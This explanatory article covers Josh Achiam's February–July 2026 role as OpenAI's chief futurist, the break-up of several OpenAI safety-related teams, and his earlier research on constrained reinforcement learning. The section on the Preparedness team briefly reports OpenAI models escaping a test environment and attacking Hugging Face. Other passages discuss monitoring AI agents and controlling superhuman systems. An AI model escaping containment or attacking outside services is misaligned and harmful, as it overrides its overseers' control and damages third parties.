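# Josh Achiam as OpenAI's chief futurist, February to July 2026

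## Achiam, Pruet and the move of February 2026

On 11 February 2026, the technology newsletter Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* that OpenAI had broken up its Mission Alignment team and moved its seven members to other teams. The same day, the team's head, Josh Achiam, announced in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, published in OpenAI's policy newsletter, that he was becoming the company's chief futurist. He would study how the world changes in response to advanced AI, working with Jason Pruet, a physicist who had spent his career in the US national laboratories and the federal government.

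Achiam held the post for less than six months. On 7 July 2026 he announced that he was leaving OpenAI. His last day would be 24 July, 163 days after the newsletter introduced him.

Achiam's old team worked on OpenAI's mission, which is the company's statement of what it is for. OpenAI had not closed its alignment research, though anyone who saw only the February headlines might have concluded that it had, because the team's name included "alignment", the usual word for the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend.

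### OpenAI's mission and AGI

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, states the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the charter came out, The Next Web, in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), reduced this to making machines smarter than people, which loses most of the content because the definition is about work and autonomy. A chatbot that drafts a good contract when a lawyer asks for one does not meet it. A system that ran a legal department better than lawyers do, with little supervision, would be a step towards it, but OpenAI would still need the same result across most of the economy, and the definition gives no test for "most".

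OpenAI also promised in the charter to try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome. The mission therefore concerns what happens to the world, and OpenAI could sell many products and still fail at it. For about sixteen months, Achiam's team was responsible for working out what "benefits all of humanity" required of the company from month to month.

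Achiam used a less demanding definition of AGI than the charter's. During a February talk at the company's online forum, recorded in *Event Replay* (OpenAI, 2026), a White House innovation fellow asked him what he meant by the term. He said he would go back to the charter, then described a system able to do most of the economically valuable work that people now do. His version omits the charter's word "autonomous" and requires only that the system can do the work, not that it outperforms humans. A system could meet his definition years before it met the charter's, so when someone at OpenAI calls AGI close, it matters which definition they are using.

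OpenAI's official wording of its mission has also changed. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the statement when it restructured into a for-profit company. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a new set of principles, which heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), found to focus less on a future AGI and more on the present. Achiam's newsletter piece, written two months earlier, still described the mission in the charter's terms.

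### Alignment research and work on a mission

Alignment research deals with a fault that can arise in the AI system itself. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, describes misalignment as a system's pursuit of objectives other than the intended ones. Its researchers distinguish this from sabotage, in which an attacker corrupts a system from outside. A corrupted system may behave much like a misaligned one, so some of the same tools detect both. But misalignment can also arise from training without an attacker, and it may get worse as systems become more capable. Alignment researchers train models, look for signs that a model is pursuing something its makers did not want, and change the training.

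Work on a company's mission deals with different questions, such as who gets to use the technology, how much risk the public will accept, and whether the company's decisions match its promises. If OpenAI built a model that always did exactly what its users intended, then sold it only to one government, the alignment researchers would have done their job but the mission would have failed. The reverse could also happen if a company offered its model to everyone on generous terms but the model misled its users.

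OpenAI's own documents treat the two separately. *Our principles* discusses the time that society and technology need to adapt to each other, but adds that this is not the only safety strategy and that the company must also "continue to do great work on technical alignment". *Built for broad benefit* calls alignment "itself a hard research problem" and says researchers will need help from AI systems that test ideas and find mistakes. It discusses public coordination separately, as something that faster technical progress makes more important.

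The border is not perfectly clear, because someone must decide which people count, and what they would accept, before an engineer can train a model to do "what people intend." Roughly this reasoning led Achiam from technical work to the mission.

### Josh Achiam

Achiam earned bachelor's degrees in physics and aerospace engineering at the University of Florida. He told the OpenAI forum that he had wanted to work on faster-than-light space travel, but decided around 2013, while applying to graduate schools, that artificial intelligence might be the better way to solve problems of that size. He went to the University of California, Berkeley, for a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences, arriving as researchers were noticing that deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, worked. He specialized in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by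 trial and error from a numerical reward. According to 吕's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (2026), his supervisor was the AI researcher Pieter Abbeel and his subject was safe exploration, or how to let a system learn from its errors when some errors are dangerous.

Achiam came to OpenAI as an intern in mid-2017, aged 25. He started full-time that December, according to *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017* (TechYes, 2026), an update from the court battle between Altman and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's co-founders. Achiam did safety research and also worked on teaching material, including *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, an introduction to his field.

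Over the following years he came to think that some safety questions had no algorithmic answer. He told the forum that what counts as safe comes partly from "negotiation with society as a whole about what counts as acceptable risk". As he described it, people first say which outcomes they feel good or bad about, then gradually turn those reactions into specifications that everyone accepts, which engineers build into the technology. The hard part is the second step, since people disagree about AI, and Achiam did not explain in the talk how they would reach agreement.

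On 25 September 2024 Altman announced that Achiam would lead the new Mission Alignment team. Mira Murati, then the chief technical officer, and two senior researchers announced their departures the same day, Platformer noted. Data Phoenix, in *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, put the team at six or seven people and described part of its job as explaining the mission to staff and the public. Achiam said his work as its head included the effects of AI on international security, ways for philanthropies to use AI, and kinds of risk that existing safety frameworks might miss.

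Much of that list would have suited a chief futurist equally well. In the courtroom update that TechYes carried, Achiam called the new role "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI", a description that also fits his old role. The larger change was in the size of his group. He had led a team of about seven, and in the forum talk he spoke of an office in which he and Pruet worked together. He called the new role "novel and experimental".

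Achiam, who held the job for less than six months, was trained in machine learning, but his new subject took in economics, science, social life and war. He called himself an amateur in history and said he collected textbooks from other fields and consulted experts. He also asked the audience for recommendations, warning that a book would take him six months to read. He had a colleague who had spent decades in security.

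### Jason Pruet

Pruet did his doctorate in physics at the University of California, San Diego, and then worked on nuclear weapons and nuclear intelligence for most of two decades. According to the profile *Dr. Jason Pruet*, he led a computational nuclear physics group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, headed an intelligence branch that examined foreign weapons programmes, and directed the Office of Engineering at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the American nuclear stockpile.

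Immediately before joining OpenAI, Pruet directed the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs. In January 2025, when the laboratory publicised its plans to use OpenAI's technology on Venado, one of its supercomputers, he welcomed the partnership as a chance to make contributions "that seemed impossible just a few years ago".

Two months later he gave the laboratory's magazine a long interview, *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025). He said that five years earlier he had thought of AI as one more useful tool, but the abilities of the largest models had changed his mind. He now wanted the government to fund AI research on the same scale as it had funded particle accelerators after the Second World War, because universities lacked access to enough machines. A typical university might own 50 or 100 of the specialised chips that AI needs,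 he said, while Venado had 2,500. He thought that if the country let private industry build everything, it could end up "a very different country". He was also uneasy about treating AI as an arms race with China, and thought that managing the risks might take new international agreements.

These views are slightly surprising from someone about to join a private AI company, but in the same interview Pruet said that industry was so far ahead, and spending so much, that partnership with it was the only possible path. He was worried about the terms of that partnership, and a job at OpenAI is one way to try to influence them.

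A November 2025 paper that Pruet co-wrote gives a better idea of what he brought to the futurist's office. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that the existing American defence programme cannot by itself keep the country secure. They say defence planners rely on weapons development keeping pace with science. Weapons take decades to develop, and scientific progress determines what an enemy might invent in the meantime. They expect AI to speed up science but not weapons development.

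They illustrate the economics with code-breaking. Half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might together produce one promising new idea a year for factoring large numbers, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 for a thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so the agents break even if each of their ideas is about one three-millionth as likely to succeed as one from the human team. These figures are only illustrative, and the comparison somewhat favors the agents because the human idea is already a promising one. The argument also requires that answers be cheap to check, as Generous and colleagues say themselves, so a thousand ideas are not much better than ten if checking them means building a submarine.

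A footnote on the title page of that paper lists Pruet as a guest scientist at Los Alamos, so he had probably left the directorship after the March interview. By 6 February 2026 he was the first author of an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, with Achiam as one of three co-authors. He seems to have joined OpenAI during 2025 and worked on the Mission Alignment team before it ended. If so, the chief futurist's office began with two members of the old team continuing part of its work.

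### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

Two of the dates below depend on the time zone. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, relayed Platformer's story from India on the morning of 12 February, when it was still the evening of 11 February in San Francisco. 秦 (2026), in *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*, a report for the Shanghai news site The Paper, dates the resignation to 8 July, but 吕 had reported it by 08:11 that morning in Beijing, when it was late afternoon on 7 July in California.

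Axios reported in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had hired Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, to lead its Strategic Futures team from July.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2017 | Achiam joins OpenAI as an intern. |
| December 2017 | Achiam becomes a full-time employee and works on safety research. |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its charter, with its definition of AGI. |
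| 25 September 2024 | Altman names Achiam head of the new Mission Alignment team. |
| 31 March 2025 | Los Alamos publishes its interview with Pruet, still director of its National Security AI Office. |
| November 2025 | Pruet co-writes a paper on AI and defence as a guest scientist at Los Alamos. |
| 6 February 2026 | Pruet, Achiam and two colleagues complete *AI and International Security* at OpenAI. |
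| 11 February 2026 | Platformer reports the end of the Mission Alignment team; OpenAI's newsletter introduces Achiam as chief futurist. |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI posts the recording of Achiam's first forum talk in the role. |
| April 2026 | Altman publishes new principles for OpenAI. |
| 18 June 2026 | Axios reports that Dean Ball is joining OpenAI. |
| 7 July 2026 | Achiam announces that he is leaving. |
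| 24 July 2026 | Achiam's last day at OpenAI. |

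## The Mission Alignment team and how it ended

Sam Altman announced the Mission Alignment team in a note to staff about executives leaving. Mira Murati resigned as chief technical officer on 25 September 2024, and by the end of that day Altman had told staff that Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, were leaving too. According to Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024), he wrote that the three had made their decisions "independently of each other and amicably". He put Mark Chen in charge of research and gave Achiam a new post, Head of Mission Alignment.

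OpenAI was then trying to raise $6.5 billion at a $150 billion valuation, according to *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down* (Brice, 2024). Altman had also told staff that the company's nonprofit structure would change, probably the next year. *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024) described the plan as shedding the nonprofit that still controlled OpenAI on paper, though a spokesman said the nonprofit would continue to exist. Appointing a head of mission alignment was reassuring in those circumstances. *OpenAI权力洗牌* (徐, 2026), a piece for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, recalled that some people had taken the appointment as a sign of recovery for the company's safety camp. Altman may have meant it that way, or he may simply have thought the job needed doing.

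### What the team was for

Altman gave Achiam the job of working across the company to get everything, including the culture, ready for OpenAI to succeed at its mission. Altman did not mention any products for Achiam to check or any power to make decisions.

Sixteen months later, after the team was gone, an OpenAI spokesperson described its role more narrowly. In Data Phoenix's wording, the team had been "a support function" that explained OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI to staff and the public. That is communications work, which is useful in a company that is hiring quickly but doesn't require anyone to ask whether OpenAI is living up to its mission.

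Achiam's list of topics (international security, AI for philanthropy, and risks that present safety frameworks miss) includes hardly any communications work and looks more like the agenda of a small research institute. The biography OpenAI posted with his forum talk falls between communications and research, describing him as "defining and evangelizing the mission". Evangelizing a mission only requires explaining it, but defining it means deciding what counts as a benefit and whether everyone is getting one, and the answers might be unwelcome to the people selling the product.

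Suppose the team had found a new kind of risk, such as governments with much more computing power out-planning their rivals in a crisis. On Achiam's account, the team's job was to notice and study it. On the spokesperson's account, it was to help staff and the public understand the risk after someone else had identified it. Altman's description suggests a third task, getting the rest of the company to act differently because of it. A team of seven could have done a little of each, so the accounts may all be partly true. The speakers also had different purposes. Altman was launching the team, the spokesperson was explaining why its closure did not matter much, and Achiam was introducing himself to a friendly audience.

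Two pieces of evidence from outside these accounts favor Achiam's and show that the spokesperson's description was incomplete at best. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on preparing for AGI, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he was working closely with Achiam to transfer some of his own team's projects to "the Mission Alignment team he is building". Brundage's team did policy research, so Achiam was taking on research within a month of his appointment. Achiam and Pruet also finished their paper on AI and international security on 6 February 2026, five days before the public learned that the Mission Alignment team had closed.

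### The dissolution

Platformer reported on 11 February 2026 that OpenAI had broken up the team "in recent weeks", so the decision probably dates from January or the first days of February. OpenAI did not announce it. In the newsletter published that day, Achiam described himself as "most recently" Head of Mission Alignment but did not mention that the team no longer existed.

A spokesperson gave reporters the remaining details, which the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua relayed from TechCrunch in *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had moved the six or seven members to other parts of the company, where they were doing similar work, but could not say which parts. According to the spokesperson, the whole company now explained the mission, and the change was an ordinary reorganization of the kind that fast-growing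 companies go through. It was unclear whether Achiam would have a team of his own.

"Similar work" is hard to assess because accounts of the team's old work differ. If the team explained the mission, its former members could do that almost anywhere in the company. If it studied neglected risks, somebody should still be studying them, and OpenAI could have said who. The work on international security had a visible successor in the office Achiam shared with Pruet, but OpenAI identified nobody who had taken over the work on philanthropy.

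OpenAI was also slow to update Achiam's title after the change. His personal website still gave the old one when dev.ua checked, and so did the biography posted with his forum talk on 26 February, directly below a line introducing him as chief futurist. This was probably carelessness, since Platformer's story had been public for two weeks by then.

### The confusion with alignment research

Some of the February coverage wrongly treated Mission Alignment as the group that made OpenAI's models safe. Panda described the team's purpose in terms of the company's AI models, and other reports said it had existed to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". If that had been right, OpenAI would have disbanded its main technical defense against misbehaving models while racing to build stronger ones.

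The quoted phrase comes from a job advertisement, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*, which uses it to describe a different team, the Alignment team. That team designs experiments, builds tests of model behavior, and trains models to follow human intent when someone is trying to make them do otherwise. A copy on a job site, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* (2024), is dated 27 August 2024, 29 days before Altman announced Mission Alignment, so the advertisement cannot have been about Achiam's group.

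OpenAI's alignment researchers also have their own blog. Its opening post, *Hello World*, says they study how to develop and deploy increasingly capable AI safely, in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement, which means AI that can build better versions of itself. They want such systems to stay controllable and open to audit. The post calls the blog a "lab notebook" written "by researchers, for researchers", which suggests that this is a different group from the Mission Alignment team, whose job was to help the public understand OpenAI's mission. The post also says that OpenAI has "dedicated research teams for alignment and safety" and that both the Alignment and Safety Systems teams were hiring.

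Those teams continued after Mission Alignment was dissolved. Three months later, on 12 May 2026, OpenAI advertised a post on one of them in *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026), with a salary of $250,000 to $445,000 plus equity. That team builds systems that supervise AI agents, including tools that review code and monitor Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Another group, which OpenAI recruited for in *Researcher, Alignment Science*, studies how to train models to act on what a user is actually asking for and to report their own limitations honestly.

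Job advertisements are good evidence that a team exists, which matters here because the press claimed that OpenAI had got rid of this one. They are weak evidence of how well a company treats its researchers, since a company can advertise for a team while giving it little computing power and ignoring its findings.

The mistake was easy to make, given the team leader's background in technical safety and the name OpenAI chose for the team.

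### Whether Achiam could stop a release

Chinese business coverage included a more specific claim when Achiam resigned in July. 吕 wrote that the February move had given him a nominal post, taken him away from front-line control of product safety, and ended his right to review new products before launch. A day later, 徐 wrote that Silicon Valley analysts generally saw the new title as a demotion presented as a promotion, because Achiam had lost a veto over real business decisions.

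Companies often let people review a product and comment on it before release without giving them a veto over whether it ships. 吕 gives no source for the right of review, and 徐 names none of the analysts.

No other account of the team includes either power. Altman asked Achiam to work across the company, which implies access to people but not necessarily authority to approve products. The spokesperson's phrase "support function" suggests a weaker role, although a spokesperson defending the closure had a motive to make the team sound unimportant. Achiam's own description of how he took part in decisions is more useful. He told the OpenAI forum that the company constantly faced complicated questions about how its technology would show up in the world, and that he liked to join those conversations and "give my two cents". Where he saw a risk, he said, he tried to "encourage" the company to address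 it. He was speaking two weeks after the dissolution became public, so he may have had more power earlier, but he didn't mention any such power when he described his old job in the same talk.

Other people at OpenAI were assigned this work. OpenAI's job listing *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* describes the Preparedness team as responsible for measuring what new models can do and keeping safeguards adequate to extreme threats. On 16 September 2024, nine days before Altman appointed Achiam, OpenAI said that a higher body, the board's safety committee, could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

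The claim is probably wrong. It may come from the same confusion over the word "alignment", since 吕 at one point translates the team's name as "goal alignment", which suggests technical control of a model. If Achiam never had a power of review, OpenAI did not take one from him in February. That only partly helps the company's case, because it would also mean that the person in charge of the mission could rely only on persuasion for sixteen months.

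### Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024

Many accounts of Mission Alignment's dissolution in February mention that OpenAI had already dissolved two other teams. The first, Superalignment, did alignment research, which some readers mistakenly thought Mission Alignment did too.

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and then chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to find out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The usual training methods rely on people judging whether a model's answers are good, which stops working once the answers are too difficult for people to judge. A reviewer can find the fault in a short program, but if a model produces a million lines of code and an argument that they are safe, the reviewer needs another way to check them. A second model could perhaps help, but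 the reviewer would have to know whether to trust it. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) described the goal more bluntly as making sure that the most advanced systems do not turn on their creators.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, for use over four years. Because the pledge was a share of a fixed amount, it would come to only 4% of the company's total computing power if that total later grew fivefold. It was still a large commitment for a safety team, and it gave outsiders a number to check the company against.

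Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same week. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. But Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to new products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. A few days later, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that the team never got close to the share it was promised.

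Sutskever started his own AI company, which had raised $1 billion by September, or about $100 million per employee by Hetzner's calculation. Leike went to Anthropic, a rival lab. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over as scientific lead for alignment at OpenAI, then left for Anthropic in August. The researchers who stayed joined other teams.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of superpowerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). His estimate did not cover the many people at OpenAI who worked on nearer problems, such as stopping a model from helping with crimes. The estimate changed as others repeated it. A month later, Brice wrote that nearly half the members of one key safety team had left, and Hetzner wrote that half of the company's AI safety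 staff had left.

The research continued in some form. In its August 2024 advertisement, published three months after it closed Superalignment, its best-known safety team, OpenAI sought people to work on methods that improve as models do and on ways for humans to supervise AI "even in highly complex situations". This is close to the problem Superalignment worked on, but under a plainer name. Superalignment's leaders had left, and OpenAI no longer made a public, measurable commitment of computing power to the work.

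### AGI Readiness, to October 2024

Brundage led OpenAI's Policy Research team and then its AGI Readiness team. He described readiness as whether OpenAI could safely handle the increasingly powerful systems it was building, and whether the rest of the world could manage them, including by regulating OpenAI. He had told executives and the board what he thought the company's gaps were. His teams had also started OpenAI's external red teaming program, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults before release, and had led the work on the first several system cards, which describe a model's risks.

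The team relied on people and access, and did not need a fifth of OpenAI's chips. Brundage had managed dozens of people over the years, and his audience included the board.

He announced his departure in October 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team as he left. He said he wanted more time for questions that affected the whole industry, had found the constraints on publishing too much, and thought people would trust policy ideas more if they came from someone without a financial interest in them. He also felt he had done much of what he came to do. He didn't explain why the team was disbanded, only where its members would go. Its economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the others joined the company's remaining teams. Some projects went to Achiam.

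Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage on policy questions such as how to test for dangerous capabilities, described the break-up in court in May 2026. Elon Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, she testified that OpenAI offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs in the company. She left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. She told the court that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did that work.

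Her testimony needs some care, because Musk's side chose her for an account that supported its case, and in the newspaper's report she places the end of Superalignment in late 2024, about half a year too late. But her account of the job offers helps in understanding February 2026, when OpenAI again said that everyone had found a place elsewhere. A company can offer every member of a team another job and still end the team's work, if none of the jobs includes that work. Campbell said this happened to her.

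In the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist who covers AI and capitalism described Brundage's resignation and the end of his team as part of a continuing shift away from OpenAI's original concern with safety. Brundage was less gloomy about the company. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready for AGI, but he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He called the recent additions to the board steps in the right direction and told most people considering a job at OpenAI to take it.

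AGI Readiness is a much closer precedent for Mission Alignment than Superalignment. Brundage and Achiam both led small groups that depended on senior people listening to them, and both looked at the company and the outside world together. Superalignment, by contrast, was a research program that needed chips. Lists of the safety teams OpenAI has closed tend to present all three as the same kind of loss, which makes the pattern look more regular than it was.

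### The dispute over what the dissolution meant

The best argument for calling February 2026 a retreat from safety concerns Brundage's projects, and it doesn't depend on the mistake about alignment research. When OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, it could tell critics that Achiam's new team would take some of the work, but it named no team to take over when it closed Achiam's. Whatever remained of those projects had lost its team twice in sixteen months, and work could have been dropped each time.

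Critics also pointed to what else the company was doing that month. In the newsletter *OpenAI: Ads In, Safety Out*, Ayesha Khanna discussed the dissolution alongside the launch of advertising in ChatGPT on 9 February and the resignation of Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher. Hitzig had warned in the New York Times on 11 February about a chatbot that has information about people's medical fears and is optimized to sell them things. Khanna also cited OpenAI's tax filings. The company had removed "safely" from its mission statement, as Gioino also reported, along with a phrase about being "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI was planning a stock market listing and was valued at more than $500 billion.

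Khanna puts the dissolution in the same week as the advertisements, but Platformer's "in recent weeks" suggests that it came earlier, and the two decisions may have been unrelated. Khanna also includes the resignation of a researcher at Anthropic, which is hardly evidence against OpenAI. The change in the mission statement is stronger evidence, because OpenAI wrote both versions. If the company was loosening its description of its purpose, the timing was awkward for closing the team responsible for that purpose. However, nobody has produced a memo or a witness connecting the new wording to the team's closure.

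OpenAI replied that the work had spread through the company and that such reorganizations were normal. Earlier, when the Superalignment team ended, Axios noted that Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety and responsibility teams, and that all these companies said the work was better done across the company than in a separate group. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions.

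The companies have a point about technical safety. A researcher who works alongside the people training a model can find a fault while there is still time to fix it, whereas a separate team may not hear of it until the launch date is set. *Hello World*, written by the alignment researchers, similarly calls alignment and safety research "the shared work of many teams", but it also says that OpenAI has teams dedicated to the subject.

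Apart from the futurist's office, OpenAI left the mission work spread across its other teams. This matters because Altman and Achiam both described part of the job as raising doubts about what other teams were doing. An employee who moved from Mission Alignment to the advertising group, for example, might come to think that matching ads to private conversations was bad for users. They would have to say so to a manager whose targets depended on those ads. On Achiam's team, they could have taken the complaint to Achiam, who had no ads to sell and would have argued the case, though he might have lost.

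In February 2026, OpenAI seems to have given up the one group it had set up to look after its mission as a whole, without cutting its alignment research. How serious that was depends on how much the group had achieved, and OpenAI has published little about that. Seven people without formal powers may have changed very few decisions. If so, reassigning them made little practical difference, but the group's limited effect also suggests that OpenAI had never given it a strong role.

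### Safety teams after February

Later changes did reach the technical teams, giving both sides more to argue about. On 10 July 2026, three days after Achiam announced his departure, Wired reported that OpenAI was placing its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive, with the new title of Vice President of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organization under a research lead.

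Critics could reasonably see this as a larger version of the February change. A supporter of the company could answer that a senior job now had safety in its title, and that its holder could now tell researchers to fix a fault instead of asking them to.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) covered the departures of Achiam, Heidecke and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, as part of a wider change of leadership. The chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer were leaving too, which makes the exits harder to explain as a purge of people who worked on safety. One unnamed source told Axios that the departures were an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly described them as a change in corporate focus. OpenAI may be replacing its safety managers and its sales chief for similar reasons, although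 a critic would say that a shift in focus towards selling more is exactly the problem.

The dispute then moved to Preparedness, the team that assesses whether models could cause catastrophes. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) repeated the report and concluded that no single team now had the whole picture. The next day a spokesperson told her publication, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The publication added the denial, admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing, and noted that nobody disputed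 the arrangement. The disagreement was over whether people who work on separate risks under separate leaders are still a team if those leaders report to one executive. By contrast, OpenAI had accepted in February that Mission Alignment was finished, and it had named no executive to be responsible for the work its members took with them.

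## Achiam's research on safe reinforcement learning and rules for chatbots

Achiam became known as a safety researcher years before he led the Mission Alignment team, through his work on safe exploration, the subject of his doctorate. A robot arm that learns by trying movements more or less at random does no harm in a simulator, but in a factory it can wreck itself or hit someone.

Achiam was publishing on safe reinforcement learning by 2017, first at Berkeley and then also at OpenAI, and the subject took up half of the dissertation he finished in 2021. In 2024, he and nine co-authors published a method for teaching chatbots which requests to refuse. For both robots and chatbots, someone had to decide what counted as harm and how much of it to tolerate before training could start.

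### Constrained Policy Optimization

One way to make a learning robot careful is to subtract points from its reward whenever it does something dangerous, but it is hard to choose how many. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried several fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot, which earned reward by running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward and far exceeded the safety limit. With a weight of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

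They proposed keeping a separate count of the dangerous events instead. A designer chooses a limit, d, and the algorithm has to solve this problem:

*maximize expected reward, with expected cost ≤ d*

"Expected" means averaged over many runs, so an occasional terrible run can still fit within the limit if the others go well. Mathematicians had studied problems of this form since at least the 1990s. But according to Achiam and colleagues, nobody had an algorithm that could train a neural network this way and keep it within or near the limit throughout training. Existing methods guaranteed that only for the finished policy (the rule the robot uses to pick its actions).

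Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, improves the policy in small steps. The robot runs under its current policy, and the algorithm uses the record of those runs to estimate how changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. The estimates are good only for policies close to the current one, because a very different policy would lead the robot into situations that the record doesn't cover. So the algorithm limits the size of each step. It measures how differently the old and new policies choose actions in the same situations, using a standard quantity called the KL divergence, and keeps the average at or below a small number, δ. Among the policies within that distance whose estimated cost is no more than d, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If the current policy's cost is so far above d that no permitted step would bring it back to d, the algorithm ignores reward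 and takes the step that reduces cost fastest.

The estimated cost can still be wrong, and Achiam and colleagues proved how wrong. After one update, the true expected cost is at most

*d + γε√(2δ) / (1 − γ)²*

The discount factor, γ, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later costs count less than immediate ones. ε is the largest difference, in any situation, that a single action by the new policy makes to the expected cost. Smaller steps bring the worst case closer to d, but slowly. If ε is unchanged, halving the possible overshoot requires a step limit a quarter as large.

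This bound can be too loose to be of practical use. For example, if γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the possible overshoot is 140. But if the robot can incur a cost of at most 1 at each time step, its total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the theorem adds no restriction. Achiam and colleagues knew that a strictly guaranteed version would have to take very small update steps, and they chose larger ones. To compensate, they added a safety margin by also counting the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state as a cost. The evidence that CPO worked therefore had to come from experiments.

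They tested CPO on simulated robots, from a simple moving point to a humanoid, which ran in circles or gathered green apples while avoiding red bombs. They compared it with a Lagrangian method, which enforces the limit with a penalty that gradually rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. CPO held the cost close to the limit almost throughout training. The Lagrangian method usually brought the cost to the limit eventually, but exceeded it first. For example, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update, and then the penalty could not rise fast enough to keep it there.

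### Safety Gym

Research groups were testing their algorithms on different tasks with different measures, so nobody could easily tell which was best. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), an announcement of 21 November that year, the company released a common set of tests. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described the design and the first results. (Dario Amodei later became chief executive of Anthropic.)

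In these tests a robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. The robot is a point that slides and turns, a small car, or a four-legged machine called Doggo. The obstacles include danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 tests, and the layout changes at the start of every run so a robot cannot succeed by memorizing a route.

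Each run lasts 1,000 steps, and a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe during it and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the limit at 25 per run, so on average a robot could do something unsafe in 2.5% of its steps. They also averaged the cost per step over all of training, because a robot that behaves well at the end may have done many unsafe things earlier. They conceded that a robot alternating between perfect and very unsafe behavior can have the same average as a steady one.

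They compared CPO with two Lagrangian methods and two standard algorithms that ignore cost, one of them PPO. The table gives averages over the 18 tests, scaled so that PPO scores 1. Excess cost is how far the robot was over the limit at the end of training.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no limit) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
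| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

Achiam's own algorithm, CPO, did much worse than the simpler methods. Its robots exceeded the limit by 59% as much as robots trained without one, compared with 2% or 3% for the others. They earned more reward, but the comparison ranked any robot that broke the limit below any that kept it. Ray and colleagues wrote that the result contradicted the one from 2017. They blamed approximation errors in CPO and inferred that the new courses were harder than the old ones.

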